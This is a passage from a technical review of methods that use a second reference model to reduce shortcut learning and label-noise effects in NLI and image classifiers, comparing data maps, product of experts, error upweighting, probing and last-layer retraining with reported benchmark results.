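A developer can instead look at the data map before training the main model. Du and colleagues count an instance as easy if it is in neither the most variable third nor the least confident third. The easy share can therefore range from 33% of the data, if the two thirds don't overlap, to 67%, if they coincide. On MNLI, it was 38% for TinyBERT and 47% for ELECTRA-Small, compared with 62 to 64% for the reference models that worked. The check was much less useful on the hate speech data, where the easy share was 58% for TinyBERT, 62%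 for ELECTRA-Small and 63 to 65% for the others.

These shares also make the distinction between ambiguous and hard-to-learn instances less clear. For RoBERTa-Large on MNLI, an easy share of 64% means that about nine in ten of the most variable pairs were also among those with the lowest confidence. If the maps of Swayamdipta and colleagues had a similar overlap, their ambiguous and hard-to-learn selections from MNLI were nearly the same data, and the 1.6-point difference between their results on NLI Diagnostics may be mostly noise.

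Weak reference models can work in a product of experts (PoE), even though TinyBERT failed with cartography. Sanh and colleagues made BERT more robust by using PoE with a TinyBERT of about the same size and accuracy as the one that failed. PoE reduces the gradient on pairs that the reference model predicts confidently and correctly, so the difficult pairs that TinyBERT never learns keep their influence. Cartography discards those pairs because their probabilities hardly change during training.

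The bag-of-words model of Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues is even less accurate than TinyBERT, but it worked because they kept the pairs it never learned. TinyBERT might therefore work in cartography if the pairs with the lowest confidence were selected. Du and colleagues did not test this, because they trained their main models only on the most variable pairs. When instances are selected by variability, the reference model needs to be accurate enough to learn most of the difficult ones by the end of training. In the MNLI experiments, 82% accuracy was too low and 86% was enough, but those figures are unlikely to apply to other tasks.

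### How far the signal transfers

FTFT depends on the same instances being difficult for different models. For DeBERTaV3 on MNLI, models of different sizes agreed on the ambiguous third almost as often as models of the same size with different random seeds. In image classification, *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (2024) attributes 85% of the variation in difficulty scores to a single factor shared across scoring methods and models. But scores from single runs were noisy, especially for some instances, which is a reason to average scores from several low-compute runs instead of relying on one.

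Transfer has limits even between capable models. When Sar-Shalom and Schwartz used DeBERTa's variability scores to train ELECTRA, average OOD accuracy rose by only 0.33 points, about a third of the gain from training DeBERTa with its own scores.

Switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA to save computation may also change the data map. LoRA, now a common way to fine-tune large models, freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Steele, 2026) followed NLI pairs that 100 people had labelled, using six models with up to 3 billion parameters. With LoRA, the loss on pairs that the annotators disagreed about rose during training in all six models. With full fine-tuning, which Steele tested only on the four smaller models, the loss on these pairs fell. A fully fine-tuned reference model may therefore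 mark such a pair as ambiguous because it learns the pair late, while a LoRA reference model may mark it as hard-to-learn.

Two methods from 2026 select training data for much larger generative models, using signals other than variability. *SPICE* (2026) reports that models of 0.5 and 7 billion parameters can select data for main models of 70 billion or more. Main models fine-tuned on the selected subsets matched or beat those fine-tuned on all the data. Selection worked less well when a Llama model selected data for a Qwen model, whereas in FTFT the best reference models came from other families.

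In *BLADE* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 37.2% accuracy after training on data chosen by a 1.1-billion-parameter model, 43.8% on data it chose itself, and 32.3% on random data. The suggested reason is that the small model treats difficult but learnable text as noise, much as TinyBERT's data map leaves out the difficult pairs. Both studies measure general performance, so they don't show whether the selected data make a model less dependent on shortcuts.

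## Hard, biased and mislabelled instances

When a reference model gets an instance wrong, that instance should get more weight if it contradicts a shortcut and none if its label is wrong.

### Four reasons for a mistake

| Reason | Premise | Hypothesis | Label in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict with a shortcut | The lawyer called the judge. | The judge called the lawyer. | Neutral |
| Difficult reasoning | Newspapers may charge as little as 5 or 6 cents per insert. | Newspaper inserts can cost as much as $5. | Neutral |
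| Wrong label | They made little effort to convert the inhabitants, despite the Jesuit presence in Asia. | The Jesuit presence in Asia helped to convert the inhabitants. | Entailment |
| Reasonable disagreement | Several guests left before dinner was served. | Some guests did not eat dinner. | Entailment |

The pair about guests is invented. A reader who chooses "neutral" could argue that the guests ate elsewhere. The pairs about inserts and Jesuits are simplified from MNLI pairs in *VariErr NLI*, for which Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 pairs, explain each label and later judge all the explanations. One annotator labelled the Jesuit pair as entailment, but all four rejected this in the second round. A model that relies on word overlap would agree with the wrong label, so the pair would not appear among the model's mistakes.

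The boundaries between the four reasons are not sharp. For the pair about inserts, one annotator chose "contradiction" and later withdrew it, but two of the other three found the explanation acceptable.

The next table shows what to expect from a reference model that receives the full input. Entropy, which is high when the model is undecided, is the only one of these signals that does not depend on the label in the data.

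| Reason | Error | Mean probability of the given label | Variability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict with a shortcut | Early in training | Low or middling | High if the model learns the pair during the run | High if the model also notices the genuine features |
| Difficult reasoning | Early or throughout | Low or middling | High if the model learns the pair during the run | Usually high |
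| Wrong label | Until the model memorises it | Very low | Low until the model memorises it | Low if the pair is otherwise easy |
| Reasonable disagreement | Depends on whose label is in the data | Middling | Mixed | High |

No signal separates wrong labels, difficulty, disagreement and conflicts with a shortcut from one another. A very low mean suggests a wrong label, but pairs that the model never learns also have very low means. Entropy can separate easy pairs with wrong labels from the rest, but it can't distinguish a conflict with a shortcut from difficulty or disagreement.

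### How repetition multiplies wrong labels

Suppose annotators mistakenly gave 20 of the 900 entailed pairs in the running example the label "not entailment". Only 2% of the data is then wrong. A reference model that relies on overlap predicts entailment for all 1,000 pairs, so it misclassifies these 20 along with the 100 real counterexamples:

- wrong labels among the errors: 20 / 120 = 17%
- training set after repeating the errors nine times: 880 + 9 × 120 = 1,960
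- wrong labels in that set: 180 / 1,960 = 9%

Weighting each instance by 1 − bᵢ has the same effect, because the errors get a weight of 0.9 and the other pairs 0.1.

Of the truly entailed pairs, 880 now have the right label and 180 copies have the wrong one. A main model that understood every pair would learn to give them a 0.83 probability of entailment, compared with 0.98 under ERM. Its answers would still be right, but more noise would reverse them. If a share η of the entailed pairs has the wrong label and each error appears λ times, the wrong copies outnumber the right ones when

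λη > 1 − η

With λ = 9, this happens above 10% noise. With λ = 6, the value Liu and colleagues chose for JTT on text, it happens above 14% noise in a task with two labels.

Real error sets could contain more wrong labels than the one in this example. On MNLI, the worst group made up only 2.2% of JTT's error set, or about 0.7% of the training data. If 2% of the training labels were wrong and the reference model misclassified all the mislabelled pairs, they would outnumber the worst group three to one.

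### Error upweighting under injected noise

*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Lee et al., 2022) flipped the labels of some training images in Waterbirds and CelebA. The paper's own method, END, repeats the instances with the highest entropy instead of the misclassified ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
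|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 68.7 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 62.9 |
| | LfF | 71.0 | 71.0 | 72.6 | 66.0 |
| | JTT | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| | END | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 81.8 |
| CelebA | ERM | 48.7 | 47.7 | 48.0 | 48.5 |
| | LfF | 78.8 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| | JTT | 82.2 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 15.1 |
| | END | 82.6 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 77.8 |

With 20% noise, JTT's average accuracy on Waterbirds was 13.5%. Random guessing between the two classes would give 50%, so the main model had learned to give the wrong answer, as the inequality predicts. LfF stayed accurate on Waterbirds, where it had gained little over ERM even without noise, but its accuracy fell sharply on CelebA with only 10% noise.

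Knowing the groups does not solve the problem. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30% label noise lowered group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 90.6% to 52.2%. One likely reason is that the groups are defined partly by label. A landbird on land that is mislabelled as a waterbird joins the small group of waterbirds on land, which group DRO emphasises.

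Their own method, POTER, gives more weight to training images whose features resemble those of minority-group validation images with the same label, rather than using the loss to choose weights. A landbird mislabelled as a waterbird does not look much like a real waterbird, so it gets little weight. POTER still reached 85.3% with 30% noise, but it needs correctly labelled validation images from every minority group. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also relies on a small set with group labels. It estimates how each training instance affects performance on that set, and gives almost all mislabelled minority instances a weight near zero.

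Noise within the minority groups causes a different problem by hiding counterexamples. If 60 of the 100 non-entailed pairs in the running example were labelled "entailment", they would appear to follow the overlap rule, and the error set would contain only 40 real counterexamples. Jo and colleagues tested a method that corrects labels using similar instances. As noise in the minority groups of Waterbirds rose from 10% to 60%, the method's worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% to 7.5%, while POTER still reached 78.3% at the highest noise level.

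All these noise experiments used images, with labels flipped mostly at random. Human annotators make more mistakes on confusing instances, so the results show how the methods can fail but don't measure how much accuracy they lose on an ordinary NLI dataset.

### Choosing instances by entropy

Removing wrong labels before looking for bias-conflicting instances can remove those instances too, because both kinds have a high loss. In *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, Ahn and Yun (2022) found that standard noise-removal methods discarded nearly all the mislabelled images in a biased dataset, but also valuable bias-conflicting ones. When they first gave the bias-conflicting images 50 times their normal weight, noise removal could keep them, but this required knowing which images they were.

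Their method, DENEB, therefore handles the shortcut first:

1. Train a reference model on all the data for a few epochs, then only on instances with a low loss, which are mostly bias-aligned and correctly labelled.
2. Compute the entropy of its prediction for each instance, ignoring the label.
3. Train the main model on instances drawn in proportion to their entropy, with a loss that limits the influence of wrong labels.

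A reference model that had learned only the overlap rule would be useless here, because it would give all 1,000 pairs in the running example a 0.9 probability of entailment and therefore the same entropy, 0.33. The model must also have learned something about the genuine feature. Suppose it gives entailment a probability of 0.97 when overlap and meaning agree, and 0.55 when they conflict. The entropies are then 0.13 and 0.69. The 20 mislabelled pairs have the lower entropy because overlap and meaning agree on them.

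DENEB reached 91.8% on coloured digits with 1% bias-conflicting images and 10% noise, compared with 39.2% for ERM, 63.2% for JTT and 29.9% for LfF. The gain was much smaller on photographs where the shortcut was distortions (26.1%, compared with 25.4% for ERM), so DENEB may have succeeded on digits largely because colour is easy for a model to learn.

Oh and colleagues prove that, for a simple linear model with two labels, wrong labels are no more common among the most uncertain instances than in the data as a whole, but are more common among instances with a high loss. They warn that a neural network can become uncertain about wrong labels as it starts to memorise them. END therefore trains its reference model with a noise-resistant loss and a penalty on overconfidence.

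*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) found that mislabelled images kept a high entropy during training, but that entropy alone could not reliably separate them from difficult images with correct labels. A better sign of mislabelling was that the model's predictions kept contradicting the given label. For difficult images with correct labels, the predictions tended to match the label at some points in training and contradict it at others.

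How quickly a model forgets an instance during continued training may offer another signal. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) trains a model on one part of the data until it fits every instance, then trains it further on another part. In a simplified linear setting, the model forgets mislabelled instances from the first part quickly, rare ones slowly and complex ones not at all. The proof assumes that the second part contains no mislabelled or rare instances, which a developer can't guarantee.

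### Finding wrong labels from training dynamics

Swayamdipta and colleagues tested whether a data map can reveal wrong labels. They flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, retrained the model and fitted a simple classifier to separate flipped from unflipped instances. The classifier reached an F1 score of 100% using only the mean probability of the given label, and 70% using only variability.

They then applied the classifier to the original data and checked samples by hand. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged instances were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. In SNLI, the shares were 76% and 4%. These figures support using a low mean to choose instances for human review, but not deleting the flagged instances automatically, because the figures combine ambiguous instances with mislabelled ones and the mean also tends to be low where annotators disagree.

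The annotations of Weber-Genzel and colleagues allow a stricter test. They count a label as an error only if every annotator who chose it later rejected their own explanation. By this definition, 129 of the 878 labels in their data were errors. The researchers ranked the labels by how likely each was to be wrong and measured average precision, which is 100% if every error ranks above every correct label:

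| Ranking | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|
| Random | 14.7 |
| Variability | 22.3 |
| Mean probability | 22.8 |
| GPT-4, shown the annotators' explanations | 31.3 |
| Number of annotators who chose the label | 40.8 |
| Judgments of the other annotators | 46.5 |
| Number of annotators, with ties broken by mean probability | 50.4 |

Mean probability on its own is only slightly better than chance here, despite its perfect score on flipped labels. Random flips mostly produce obvious mistakes, but the errors in this test are mixed in with labels that people can reasonably defend. The test is also unusually hard because all 500 pairs came from a collection chosen for disagreement and the small reference model was trained only on those pairs. Still, the last row suggests that training dynamics add useful information when each instance has several human labels.

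In experiments on SNLI, *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) found that removing either mislabelled or ambiguous instances improved test accuracy, but removing the ambiguous ones also made the model overconfident.

### Wrong labels in data for generative models

Hanafi, Jindal and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Noise in Human-Created Datasets using Training Dynamics from Generative Models*, argue that the signals used for BERT do not carry over directly to models that generate text, because the confidence of such models is unreliable. Their method, TDRanker, fine-tunes a model for 20 epochs and ranks each instance by the share of epochs in which the output matches the given answer:

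cᵢ = (1/E) Σₑ 1[output after epoch e matches the given answer]

In one experiment, 5 or 10% of the labels in three datasets were flipped. Among the 10% of instances that ranked lowest with GPT-2, a small generative model from 2019, the share of wrong labels was 34% on QNLI, 11% on OpenBookQA (multiple-choice science questions) and 42% on MELD (emotions in dialogue), compared with 4 to 9% among randomly selected instances. With BERT, the ranking did no better than random selection on OpenBookQA.

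Correcting the labels raised GPT-2's accuracy on QNLI from 72% to 79%, compared with 73% after correcting a random tenth. On OpenBookQA, accuracy rose from 27% to 50%, but it also rose to 47% with random corrections, so most of that gain probably came from the 20 extra epochs of training.

Ranking by average confidence did worse, finding only 2% wrong labels on QNLI with GPT-2. This is not a fair test of cartography, because Hanafi and colleagues measured the model's confidence in its own output, while a data map uses the probability of the given label. When a model confidently contradicts a wrong label, the first measure is high and the second is low.

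TDRanker also ranked 600 real questions about government services, which annotators had labelled by whether they could be understood without the preceding conversation. A researcher found problems in 52 of the 100 lowest-ranked questions and in one of the 100 highest-ranked. Twenty of the 52 were badly written but not mislabelled. The other 48 of the lowest 100 were sound, so the ranking is more useful for choosing what to recheck than what to delete. The models were all small, and the researchers caution that the results may not hold for larger ones.

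### The case for keeping bias-aligned instances

Deleting every instance that the reference model gets right would make label noise much worse. In the running example, only the 120 pairs that the model gets wrong would remain, and every truly entailed pair among them would be mislabelled. The 880 pairs it gets right follow the shortcut, but they are also the evidence that entailed pairs should be labelled "entailment".

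Amirkhani and Pilehvar argue that whether an instance is biased depends on whether the main model uses the shortcut on it. Besides the hypothesis-only model, they tested TinyBERT as a reference model on MNLI. TinyBERT and the main model both classified 6,090 instances correctly, but they relied on clearly different words in 32% of them. On FEVER, the share was close to half. In one FEVER instance, the reference model relied on the word "only" in the claim, while the main model also used the mismatch between "film" in the evidence and "podcast" in the claim.

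On FEVER, the differences were most common for supported claims and least common for refuted ones, where the main model tended to use the same cues as the reference model. A similar pattern appeared on MNLI with the hypothesis-only model. Amirkhani and Pilehvar therefore suggest, but did not test, setting weights by class as well as by the reference model's loss, and reducing them less for supported claims.

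Class-based weights could bring the shortcut back. In the running example, all the bias-aligned pairs are entailed, so raising that class's weight from 0.1 to 0.2 would double its initial pull on overlap from 45 to 90, while the opposing pull would still be 45. Modarressi and colleagues' later loss avoids this problem because it sets the correction separately for each instance.

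## Whether the main model has unlearned the shortcut

When a main model beats an ERM model on HANS, it is tempting to conclude that it has unlearned the overlap shortcut. Three different changes could explain the better score:

- The model no longer encodes the shortcut, so its internal representation of a pair does not reveal whether the overlap is high.
- The model still encodes the shortcut but no longer uses it to choose a label.
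- The model has moved to another shortcut, which HANS does not test.

Suppose a network reduces each pair to three numbers, each +1 or −1: b for high overlap, g for actual entailment and s for some other shortcut, such as sentence length. Its last layer computes 2b + g and predicts entailment if the result is positive. In HANS, b is always +1, so the result is 3 or 1 and the model always predicts entailment. If the last layer changes to compute g alone, every prediction is correct, although the network still computes b. If the last layer instead computes 2s + g, and s is unrelated to the label in HANS, accuracy on the non-entailed half rises from 0 to 50%, although the model still uses a shortcut.

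### Reading the shortcut from the representation

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov tested whether debiased models still encode the shortcut. They removed the last layer of a fine-tuned BERT and trained a linear probe to predict a property of the input from the vector that this layer normally receives. The properties were whether every hypothesis word occurs in the premise, whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, and whether the hypothesis contains any of 27 negative words. Half of the instances in each probing set had the property.

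With enough data, a probe can learn to extract information that is hard to find, so its accuracy is a poor measure of how accessible the information is. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also counted the bits needed to send the correct answers given the vectors, as Lovering and colleagues did, and turned the count into a score called compression:

1. Send the answers for the first 2% of the instances at one bit each.
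2. Train the probe on them and use its probabilities to encode the next block. An answer to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
3. Retrain the probe on everything sent so far, and repeat until all the answers are sent.
4. Divide the number of answers by the total number of bits.

A compression of 1 means the vectors don't help. The MNLI overlap set has 18,542 training instances, so a compression of 3.2 corresponds to about 5,800 bits and 4.8 to about 3,900.

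The table shows the results for word overlap on MNLI, averaged over five runs. The last column is accuracy on the non-entailed pairs in the lexical overlap part of HANS.

| Training | Reference model | Compression | Probe accuracy (%) | HANS, non-entailed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | – | 1.9 | 77.4 | – |
| ERM | – | 3.2 | 88.8 | 38.9 |
| PoE | Overlap features | 4.0 | 91.7 | 65.3 |
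| Debiased focal loss | Overlap features | 4.0 | 92.6 | 67.4 |
| Confidence regularisation | BERT-base, 2,000 instances | 4.6 | 92.3 | 53.2 |
| PoE | TinyBERT | 3.6 | 90.9 | 63.5 |
| Debiased focal loss | TinyBERT | 4.8 | 93.6 | 75.3 |

Fine-tuning with ERM had already made overlap easier to extract from the model, and it was easier still to extract from all eight debiased models in the experiment, including three not shown here. Raising the focal loss exponent γ from 1 to 4, which strengthens the correction, also raised compression. On this evidence, the debiased models still encode overlap.

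The paper's broader conclusion, that more robust models encode more of the shortcut, has weaker support. Mendelson and Belinkov correlated robustness with compression in seven combinations of dataset and shortcut. Six correlations were positive, the highest at 0.76, and one was −0.26. Each used only six to eight models, too few for any to be significant at the 5% level. Some models were also exceptions to the trend. On SNLI, two debiased models did better on HANS than the ERM model but made overlap harder to extract. On MNLI, every debiased model made negative words easier to extract, but several did no better on the hard split.

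One possible explanation for the higher compression is overcorrection. A main model that has learned the reverse of the shortcut must still detect overlap to predict the opposite label, and a larger γ makes overcorrection more likely. Mendelson and Belinkov did not test this. They did check whether the debiased models had become more informative in general, by probing for nine linguistic properties such as tense and whether the subject is singular or plural. Compression was slightly higher than with ERM on all nine, but most of the differences were within the variation between runs.

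None of this shows that the debiased models use overlap. In the small example above, a probe recovers b perfectly whether the last layer computes 2b + g or g alone. Encoding overlap may be useful, since a model that detects a risky pair could examine it more closely. Mendelson and Belinkov themselves note that more accessible bias isn't necessarily a bad trait.

Showing that a model uses a shortcut requires changing something and checking whether the prediction changes. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews as shortcuts and looked for the attention heads (components that pass information between words) that process those names. They found heads that pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review, and switching those heads off reduced the effect. The same intervention on a debiased main model could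 show whether the model uses the shortcut or merely encodes it.

### When reliance moves to another shortcut

Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, looked at predictions instead of representations. They built six two-label tasks, three on number sequences and three on English sentences, and planted two shortcuts in each. The targeted shortcut was a particular word or number. The hidden one was a match between the two inputs, such as the same last number in both sequences. The bias-only probabilities covered only the targeted shortcut, as if the developer did not know about the hidden one.

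Because the two shortcuts were independent of each other and of the genuine feature, the researchers could measure reliance on a shortcut as the share of predictions that match the label it suggests, with 50% meaning no reliance. The table gives average percentages over five runs of BERT. The accuracy columns come from test data without either shortcut.

| Task | Targeted, ERM | Targeted, PoE | Hidden, ERM | Hidden, weights | Hidden, PoE | Hidden, confidence reg. | Accuracy, ERM | Accuracy, PoE |
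|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare first numbers | 98.6 | 50.2 | 53.4 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 58.7 | 94.5 | 94.0 |
| Compare sums | 97.8 | 49.9 | 60.6 | 90.4 | 62.7 | 56.3 | 83.0 | 80.8 |
| Divisibility of sums | 97.9 | 50.2 | 68.7 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 76.0 | 49.9 | 50.0 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 90.2 | 49.5 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 82.5 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| "And" and "or" | 84.7 | 49.5 | 63.7 | 90.4 | 74.6 | 62.7 | 100.0 | 93.8 |
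| Common sense | 92.4 | 47.7 | 72.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 65.2 | 50.2 | 50.6 |

PoE and instance weighting removed nearly all reliance on the targeted shortcut and increased reliance on the hidden one in all six tasks. Both methods would have appeared successful each time on a challenge set for the targeted shortcut, but accuracy without shortcuts rose clearly in only one task, by 2.5 points with PoE. Confidence regularisation moved less reliance to the hidden shortcut, increasing it in three tasks and reducing it in the other three, but left more reliance on the targeted one.

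The main model can rely more on the hidden shortcut in this way without learning anything new about it. Suppose shortcut A is right on 90% of the training instances and the hidden shortcut, B, is right on 80%, independently of A, and the genuine feature is too hard to learn. The best score under ERM weights A by log 9 ≈ 2.2 and B by log 4 ≈ 1.4, so A decides whenever the two disagree. On test data where neither is related to the label, all predictions match A and half match B. PoE with a calibrated model of A removes A's weight and leaves B's at 1.4, so all predictions now match B.

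This is close to what happened on the divisibility and common-sense tasks, where accuracy without shortcuts was at chance throughout. Ravichander and colleagues also trained models on versions of the tasks with only the targeted shortcut, so the models had no other shortcut to rely on. Accuracy on both tasks still stayed near chance, since removing a shortcut helps only if the model can learn the task. Of the other four tasks, only comparing first numbers clearly benefited, where accuracy rose from 86.7% with ERM to 95.2% with PoE and 95.5% with instance weights.

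When the synonym task had more wrong labels, ERM and confidence regularisation relied more on the targeted shortcut, while PoE, weighting and deletion relied more on the hidden one. Ravichander and colleagues repeated the main experiment with DeBERTa-Large, a stronger model, and reached the same conclusions. The planted shortcuts are much cleaner than natural ones, so the experiments show that reliance can shift between shortcuts but not how far it shifts on MNLI. Liu, Zheng and colleagues found that correcting for sentence length lowered accuracy on HANS, which hints that reliance may also shift on natural data.

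*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) found the same problem in image classification with two shortcuts. The images showed cars pasted onto urban or rural backgrounds, next to an urban or rural object such as a fireplug or a cow. The background and the object each matched the type of car in 95% of the training images. Methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts often reduced it for one and increased it for the other. Worst-group accuracy is not enough to show this, because the worst group tends to be the 0.25% of images where both shortcuts fail. The paper therefore also measured the loss of accuracy when only the background is unusual for the type of car, and when only the object is. An NLI developer could do the same with separate tests for overlap, negation and length.

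In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to maximise the score from a reward model, which rates answers, minus a penalty for length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the Llama model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither of these last two changes occurred without the penalty. They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none with enough evidence to rule out that the correction had moved the problem elsewhere.

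They also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from the substitution of one shortcut for another, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The proof does not carry over directly to NLI, because it relies on training changing which answers the model produces. An NLI classifier does not choose its test pairs, so a test for the second shortcut can reveal the substitution if someone thinks to build one.

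### Retraining only the last layer

If an ERM model already encodes the genuine features and merely gives them too little weight, correcting the last layer should be enough. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* under the name deep feature reweighting (DFR):

1. Train a model on D with ERM, discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
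2. Take held-out data with group labels, and sample the same number of instances from each group.
3. Compute the frozen model's vector z for each of these instances, and fit a new linear classifier that predicts the label from z.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with ten random samples and average the classifiers' weights.

A penalty on the absolute size of the weights lets the classifier drop irrelevant features. In the example with b and g, the old last layer computes 2b + g. In group-balanced data, b no longer predicts the label, so the new last layer learns to use g alone.

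The evidence that ERM learns the genuine features comes mainly from images. When the background matched the bird in 95% of the Waterbirds training photographs, an ERM model had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, but it reached 93.7% on the same birds against a plain grey background. When the background always matched in training, worst-group accuracy fell to 38.4%, but the model still reached 94.0% against grey. A model trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%.

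However, much of this knowledge may come from pretraining. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) fitted a last layer to an image model that had never trained on Waterbirds, and it reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group. Fine-tuning the rest of the model before fitting the last layer raised this only to 92.9%.

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on pictures with an easy digit in the top half as the shortcut and the genuine feature in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new linear classifier could still recover the genuine feature well when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a car or truck. When the digit matched the label 99% or 95% of the time, the new classifier recovered all three kinds of feature.

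Izmailov and colleagues asked whether training the whole model for robustness produces better features than ERM. They compared ERM with group DRO and with weighting by group or class, before and after applying DFR. On Waterbirds, DFR raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90.0%. On all six datasets, including MNLI and CivilComments, the robust methods' advantage after DFR was at most one or two points. DFR generally did not improve the best group DRO models, which suggests that group DRO had worked mainly by finding good weights for the last layer.

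The results on early stopping fit the same account. Early stopping often made a large difference to worst-group accuracy before DFR, but little difference after it. Late in training, the last layer apparently gives the shortcut more weight, while the model retains the information about the genuine features.

### Why last-layer retraining works

Later experiments showed that retraining the last layer on held-out data could help even when that data had the same imbalance as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that the explanation was neural collapse, in which the vectors of all training instances in a class converge on the class average. Under this hypothesis, the majority group dominates that average and distorts the last layer, while held-out instances remain spread out and allow a better fit.

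The measurements did not support this hypothesis. The vectors had not collapsed even after more than three times the usual training, and the retrained layer was still far from the largest-margin boundary that the hypothesis required. Margins on the held-out data also predicted accuracy poorly.

The results supported a simpler explanation based on group balance. Hill and colleagues varied the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups, separately in the training and held-out data, while keeping the amount of data constant. They trained the ERM models used for comparison on both sets. Retraining the last layer tended to beat ERM only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy closely followed that of a whole model trained with ERM at the same balance, with correlations above 0.9.

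Last-layer retraining did less well on MNLI, where the classes are already balanced. With ordinary held-out data, ERM was more robust than every form of last-layer retraining tested. Worst-group accuracy also fell as the groups approached equal size.

Nguyen and colleagues argue for using held-out data even when the training set has group labels. A large network memorises its minority instances, so a last layer fitted to those instances has little error left to correct. In a two-dimensional plot of the vectors for Waterbirds photographs, the minority groups appeared better separated from the majority in unseen photographs than in training ones.

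Last-layer retraining can also use a reference model's mistakes instead of group labels. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) gives each held-out instance a weight proportional to

β_y exp(−γ p̂)

where p̂ is the ERM model's probability for the correct label, β_y compensates for class size and γ sets the strength. With γ = 2, an instance with p̂ = 0.1 gets about five times the weight of one from the same class with p̂ = 0.9. Hill and colleagues attribute AFR's success to the better balance between groups that these weights indirectly produce. It is the same signal that JTT and weighting with a bias-only model use, but AFR trains only one full model.

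### What a second full model can add

These results weaken the case for training a second model when the ERM model already contains the genuine features. Fitting a linear layer takes minutes and has one main setting to tune. With group-balanced data, it gave slightly better worst-group accuracy than JTT on MNLI and CivilComments. The case for PoE with a known shortcut is stronger, because a bias-only model can replace group labels during training.

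A second model could also help when the last layer receives too little information about the genuine features. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network can discard important attributes before its last layer. They selected features from all layers for the new classifier and improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. This method recovers lost information without a second model, but only if some layer computes the relevant features.

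Izmailov and colleagues did not include PoE, LfF or JTT in their comparison, so it remains open whether these methods produce better features than ERM. The probing results show that debiasing changes the representation, but not that it improves the genuine features. The MNLI experiments with DFR concern negation, so they do not show that a new last layer would correct the overlap errors in HANS. A direct test would retrain the last layers of an ERM model and a PoE main model on the same balanced pairs, then compare the two models on HANS. If they scored the same, the second full training run would have added nothing beyond what retraining a linear layer can achieve.

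## Out-of-distribution accuracy compared

Published experiments on dual-model methods differ in much more than the method, so ranking the methods by their reported gains would not show which works best. A fair comparison needs the same main model, the same fine-tuning data, several random seeds, and test sets other than the ones the methods target.

### Why published gains cannot be ranked

Baseline accuracy varies between research groups by more than most of the reported gains. For BERT-base trained with ERM on MNLI, reported accuracy on HANS ranges from 52.4% to 63.8%.

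The length of fine-tuning explains part of this spread. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base for 20 epochs in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. The model's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. It reached 62.5% on HANS, almost nine points above the 53.8% that McCoy and colleagues had measured after less fine-tuning. A method that trains for more epochs than its baseline, as DRiFt did, may owe part of its gain to the extra epochs.

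How much effort goes into tuning the baseline also matters. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% for JTT and 72.6% for ERM. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method, ran each combination five times and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. With this tuning, ERM reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and JTT 85.6%. On CelebA, ERM reached 79.7% and JTT 75.6%, though JTT's standard deviation was 7.7 points.

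Another flaw is tuning on OOD data. Clark and colleagues tuned their penalty this way, and Du and colleagues tuned their stopping rule. Such results show what a method can achieve when the developer already has data on which the shortcut fails. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. JTT lost 19.7 points and ERM 15.6, which put JTT behind ERM.

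Delzer and Bender make a related criticism in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They argue that the original papers often validate on data with plenty of minority instances, which makes tuning easier than it would be in practice. When they tested methods on images with a shortcut as strong in the validation data as in the training data, model selection became unreliable. The most consistent method added edited images to the training data to break the correlation. They compared it with group DRO and last-layer retraining, but not with PoE or JTT.

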